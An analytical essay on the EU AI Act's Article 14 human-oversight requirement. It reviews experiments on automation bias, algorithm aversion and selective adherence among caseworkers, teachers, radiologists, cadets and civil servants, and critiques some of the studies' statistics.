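As of October 2026, nobody has to comply with these requirements, because an amendment that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the law's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. There is therefore no evidence yet of how reviewers behave under Article 14.

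The duty concerns awareness, but a reviewer can be well aware of automation bias and still show it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the law for placing this duty mainly on providers. Automation bias also has causes in the workplace, which the organisation using the system controls. The provision doesn't mention the opposite error of rejecting good advice, or address whether the same reviewers would follow a colleague's wrong recommendation as readily. If they would, a warning about AI addresses only part of the problem.

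*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the caseworker has an override button and has attended a course on automation bias, but finding out how many wrong scores she overrides requires an experiment.

### Can reviewers do it?

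Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He concluded that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms as the policies intend, and he argues that the evidence suggests they can't. He adds that the policies therefore do harm, because they give the public a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility, since a human officially made the decision.

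Green would require an agency first to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan. Hindi (2025) reports in *Green* that in February 2025 Green also described a practical obstacle, which is that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

The best answer comes from a study of an office much like the caseworker's. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied staff in the United States who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff were making real decisions about families, and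 no researcher had told them to look for mistakes.

This is good evidence against the claim that reviewers can't detect errors. But staff had other information about each family, and a score that conflicts with such information is easier to doubt than a plausible wrong one. The result also comes from only one tool and one kind of fault. Green's proposal still largely holds, because an agency that wants to rely on its reviewers would need evidence that they can do what these staff did. Since no colleague's scores went wrong in the same way, the study can't show whether staff were more or less alert to the software's errors than they would have been to a person's.

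### Advice that fits a stereotype

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a human expert in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction from one of these sources about how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

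Participants didn't follow the algorithm more than the human expert in any of the three experiments. This is evidence against algorithm appreciation, though Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, like Marchand and colleagues, describe it as a lack of automation bias.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and its strength did not differ significantly between the algorithm's predictions and the expert's.

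Comparing the average weight people give to each source's advice would miss this problem. Suppose the software and a colleague each give wrongly high scores to 100 minority families and 100 other families. If a caseworker accepts 60 of the scores for minority families and 40 of the others from each source, she treats the software and her colleague identically, but she sends 50% more needless visits to minority families.

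The civil servants in the third experiment did not show selective adherence. They took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the scandal's effect from other differences between the civil servants and the earlier participants. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from people who were not recruited as officials.

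Officials may still prefer advice that matches what they already think, whether or not it involves a stereotype. *'Just like I thought'* (2023) reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations from a mock predictive policing system when these agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations didn't increase their trust. The experiment didn't include a human advisor, so the officers might have been just as selective with a colleague's suggestions.

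In an experiment published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers would stop an AI system from discriminating. The 1,400 participants, professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias but still reflected the reviewers' own prejudices. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

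The experiment shows that reviewers let discriminatory recommendations through, which is troubling for any law that relies on them to protect fundamental rights. However, it compared two AI systems, not an AI system and a person, so it doesn't show whether reviewers would have treated a colleague's recommendations differently. A reviewer who sees one applicant at a time also has little chance of noticing that a system discriminates, because the pattern appears only across many applicants.

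### Identifying aircraft with a "team member"

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports one of the largest comparisons of AI and human advice. In 2022, the researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. They then saw a suggestion from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was right, and described each advisor as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

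The analyst was called a team member but was not a familiar colleague. Participants knew only how much training and testing the analyst had had.

On average, participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn report that when the advisor was described as well tested, people switched most often for the human analyst, but when it was described as still in testing, they switched more often for the AI. They suggest that people regard a program still in testing as better than an analyst at the same stage. The reversal must be small, though, because in their regressions the well-tested description raised switching by 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the human.

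One regression seems to show a clear preference for the AI, with 4.5 percentage points more switching. The number of observations implies, however, that the comparison group combines about 40,000 rounds with human advice and 10,000 rounds with no advice, in which nobody could switch. If people had switched in exactly 23 per cent of rounds for both sources, this mixture alone would produce a gap of

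0.23 − 0.23 × 40,255 / 50,257 = 0.046, or 4.6 points.

The coefficient is therefore just what one would expect if people treated the AI and the analyst alike.

In five practice rounds without time pressure, participants got 2.65 right on average, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. They could hardly check anyone's suggestion. Their behaviour may be better evidence of how people act when they can't tell which answer is right than of how a trained analyst reviews a recommendation.

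*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy. The cadets averaged 77 per cent in practice. According to the paper's text, they switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds for the AI and 6.1 per cent for the human analyst, a difference that was not statistically significant. How well the advisor had been tested mattered more: the cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds for the well-tested advisor and 4.6 per cent for the other. However, a table in the paper gives an overall switching rate of 14 per cent, so the levels are uncertain.

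Kahn and colleagues also compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong suggestion in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the survey group in 9.0 per cent, counting rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the rates estimated with the statistical model are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the survey group.

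The researchers conclude that training may protect future officers from automation bias. The cadets did know more about AI than the public sample, but they also answered three years later, all attended one American academy, and were 72 per cent male, compared with 43 per cent of the public. The model adjusts for skill in practice, knowledge of AI, age and sex, but it can't adjust for the gap in time. The researchers also ran this analysis only for AI advice. Cadets may resist wrong advice from a human analyst equally well, in which case the training has taught them something about advice in general.

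Their finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds is harder to accept. According to the paper, this analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have seen it about 524 times (236 × 5 × 4/9). The analysis covers 516 rounds, nearly all of them. It therefore seems to include cadets who were right from the start, saw correct advice and sensibly kept their answer. Counting them as averse to the algorithm would greatly exaggerate the aversion.

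### Teachers checking grades

In contrast to these null results, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found that people corrected some errors less fully when the errors seemed to come from a computer. The researchers asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review one piece of student work already graded 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting.

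The grade was always a 5. Half the teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and the other half saw work that deserved a 2, so the grade was three points too harsh or too lenient. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

| | Harsh grade | Lenient grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fair grade | 8 | 2 |
| Grade shown | 5 | 5 |
| Average distance from fair grade, colleague label | 1.38 | 1.93 |
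| Average distance from fair grade, AI label | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Adjusted difference (AI minus colleague) | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| 95% interval | 0.10 to 0.50 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

Teachers in the experiment gave no first answer, but the fair grade can be used in its place. When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers ended up at most 0.46 (1.38/3) of the way from the fair grade to the harsh one if it came from a colleague, and at most 0.53 (1.58/3) if it came from the AI. These figures are upper limits because some teachers may have missed the fair grade for other reasons. Teachers evidently gave the harsh grade a lot of weight whoever supplied it, even though they could have shown it was wrong by counting to five.

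Goulas and colleagues report that final grades remained 22 per cent further from the fair grade under the AI label. That figure uses the adjusted difference of 0.30, while the unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or about 14 per cent. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an account of the research, says that teachers were less likely to correct the AI's harsh grades, but the researchers measured the distance from the fair grade, not the share of teachers who made a correction.

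For lenient grades, the label made no detectable difference. The interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, although a test that combined both kinds of grade found that the label's effect differed between them. Teachers were too ready to accept the AI's harsh grades, compared with a colleague's, but they ended up even further from the fair grade when the mistake was lenient. This happened under both labels, so the AI label does not explain it.

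It is unclear why harshness should help the AI. In the Monash account, Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The paper's statistical analysis attributes most of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability, but that is hard to reconcile with its report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both situations. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may also have been justifying that choice.

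The label's effect on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. These comparisons are tentative because the estimates for different groups overlap. They also don't fit well with the aircraft experiment, where people with a moderate background in AI relied on it most and those with the strongest background relied on it least. People who feel confident with technology may not know more than others about how AI fails.

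The human source was a "colleague" without a name or a record, so teachers could rely only on what they thought of colleagues in general. Despite that limit, this is the best evidence that professionals more often leave a computer's error uncorrected than a person's. The doctors in the experiments by Gaube and colleagues and by Vodrahalli and colleagues showed no such difference in their decisions, and neither did the civil servants studied by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc. Even the teachers showed it for only one kind of mistake.

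### Professionals who don't defer

Radiologists did not closely follow an accurate AI in a study by Agarwal and colleagues, which suggests that reviewers do not generally defer to computers. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they had professional radiologists assess cases with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI predictions did not consistently improve them.

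Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal decision-maker who combines all the evidence correctly. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also ignored the overlap between the AI's prediction and what they had already seen in the image (correlation neglect), which can lead them to give the AI too much weight. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid both errors, a hospital would usually do better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist with AI help.

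The radiologists received no predictions from another doctor, so it's unclear whether they undervalued the AI because it was a computer or because they undervalue all advice, as people in judge-advisor experiments usually do. The result counts against a general tendency to defer, but it isn't evidence of algorithm aversion.

In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed street-level officials about how they used algorithmic tools and found a similar pattern. Most combined the tool with their own judgment, some ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. However, the interviews with pilots showed that people don't always know how much a recommendation has influenced them, and an official is unlikely to volunteer that she lets the software decide.

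Boussioux and colleagues found that people who screened innovations deferred more to AI. Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, an interview with Boussioux, describes how experts and non-experts assessed entries to a 2024 competition for ideas to improve global health. Screeners followed the AI's recommendations more when it also explained them, and the explanations had the strongest effect when it recommended rejecting an entry. The experts examined the suggestions more critically than the non-experts did but usually ended up agreeing with them, so the AI didn't save them time.

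Greater agreement can be consistent with good review. Boussioux says that AI help improved the screening overall, and a good explanation ought to persuade people when the recommendation is right. But it may also persuade them when the recommendation is wrong. In the interview, Boussioux doesn't mention a condition in which screeners received a human's recommendation, with or without reasons. A colleague's written reasons for rejecting an entry might have been just as persuasive, and the larger effect for rejections may reflect how people treat negative advice in general.

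### What the experiments leave out

Reviewers at work have less time per decision than the teachers had. Suppose the caseworker has to clear 60 files in a seven-hour day, and needs 20 minutes to read a file well enough to know whether its score is wrong. She can read only 21 files that closely, so if nothing indicates which scores are wrong, she will catch at most 35 per cent of the wrong ones, however sceptical she is. The same limit would apply to scores from a colleague.

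Organisations often buy software to reduce the time people spend on each decision. Kahn and colleagues describe an American military unit in which 20 people using an AI targeting system did what had taken a staff of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Even if all 20 are well trained, far fewer people can notice a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase overreliance on automated advice.

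Errors are usually much rarer at work than in these experiments. The teachers' grade was always wrong, and so was about half the advice on aircraft. If one risk score in 50 is wrong, the caseworker must spend nearly 17 hours reading files for each wrong score she finds. She would soon learn that checking rarely finds an error. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. None of these studies tested whether a human colleague who is nearly always right has the same effect.

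Warning reviewers about errors may help keep them alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 article, 93 per cent of participants who had been warned later said they had noticed errors in an AI's results, compared with 81.6 per cent of those who hadn't. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often it was wrong, at 24.4 and 20.5 per cent. Participants who had accepted more of its biased advice tended to say they had followed it more, so they were often aware that they had relied on it. This is a reason to doubt that the awareness Article 14 requires will be enough unless reviewers also have the time and authority to act on it.

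The caseworker could also lose her job over a bad decision, whereas the cadets took part for a tiny amount of course credit and the teachers for a 50-cent donation to charity. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people who must answer for their decisions show less automation bias, but the effect depends largely on which decisions they must answer for. If a child comes to harm after the caseworker overrules a high score, she is on record as having ignored a warning, but if the harm follows a low score she accepted, she can point to the software. An office that investigates only overrides therefore gives reviewers a reason to agree with the score even when they don't trust it.

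Military accidents suggest that high stakes don't consistently make people rely on a computer more or less. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. In 2003, errors in Patriot missile systems' automated target identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

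Reviewers also see the advice at different points. Participants in the aircraft experiment identified each plane before they saw any advice, while the teachers saw the grade of 5 before they gave their own. This could help explain why only the teachers treated the computer's errors differently, but Gaube's doctors also saw the advice first and showed no detectable difference. To get the caseworker's independent judgment, her office would have to hide the score until she had recorded her own estimate, and give her time to form one.
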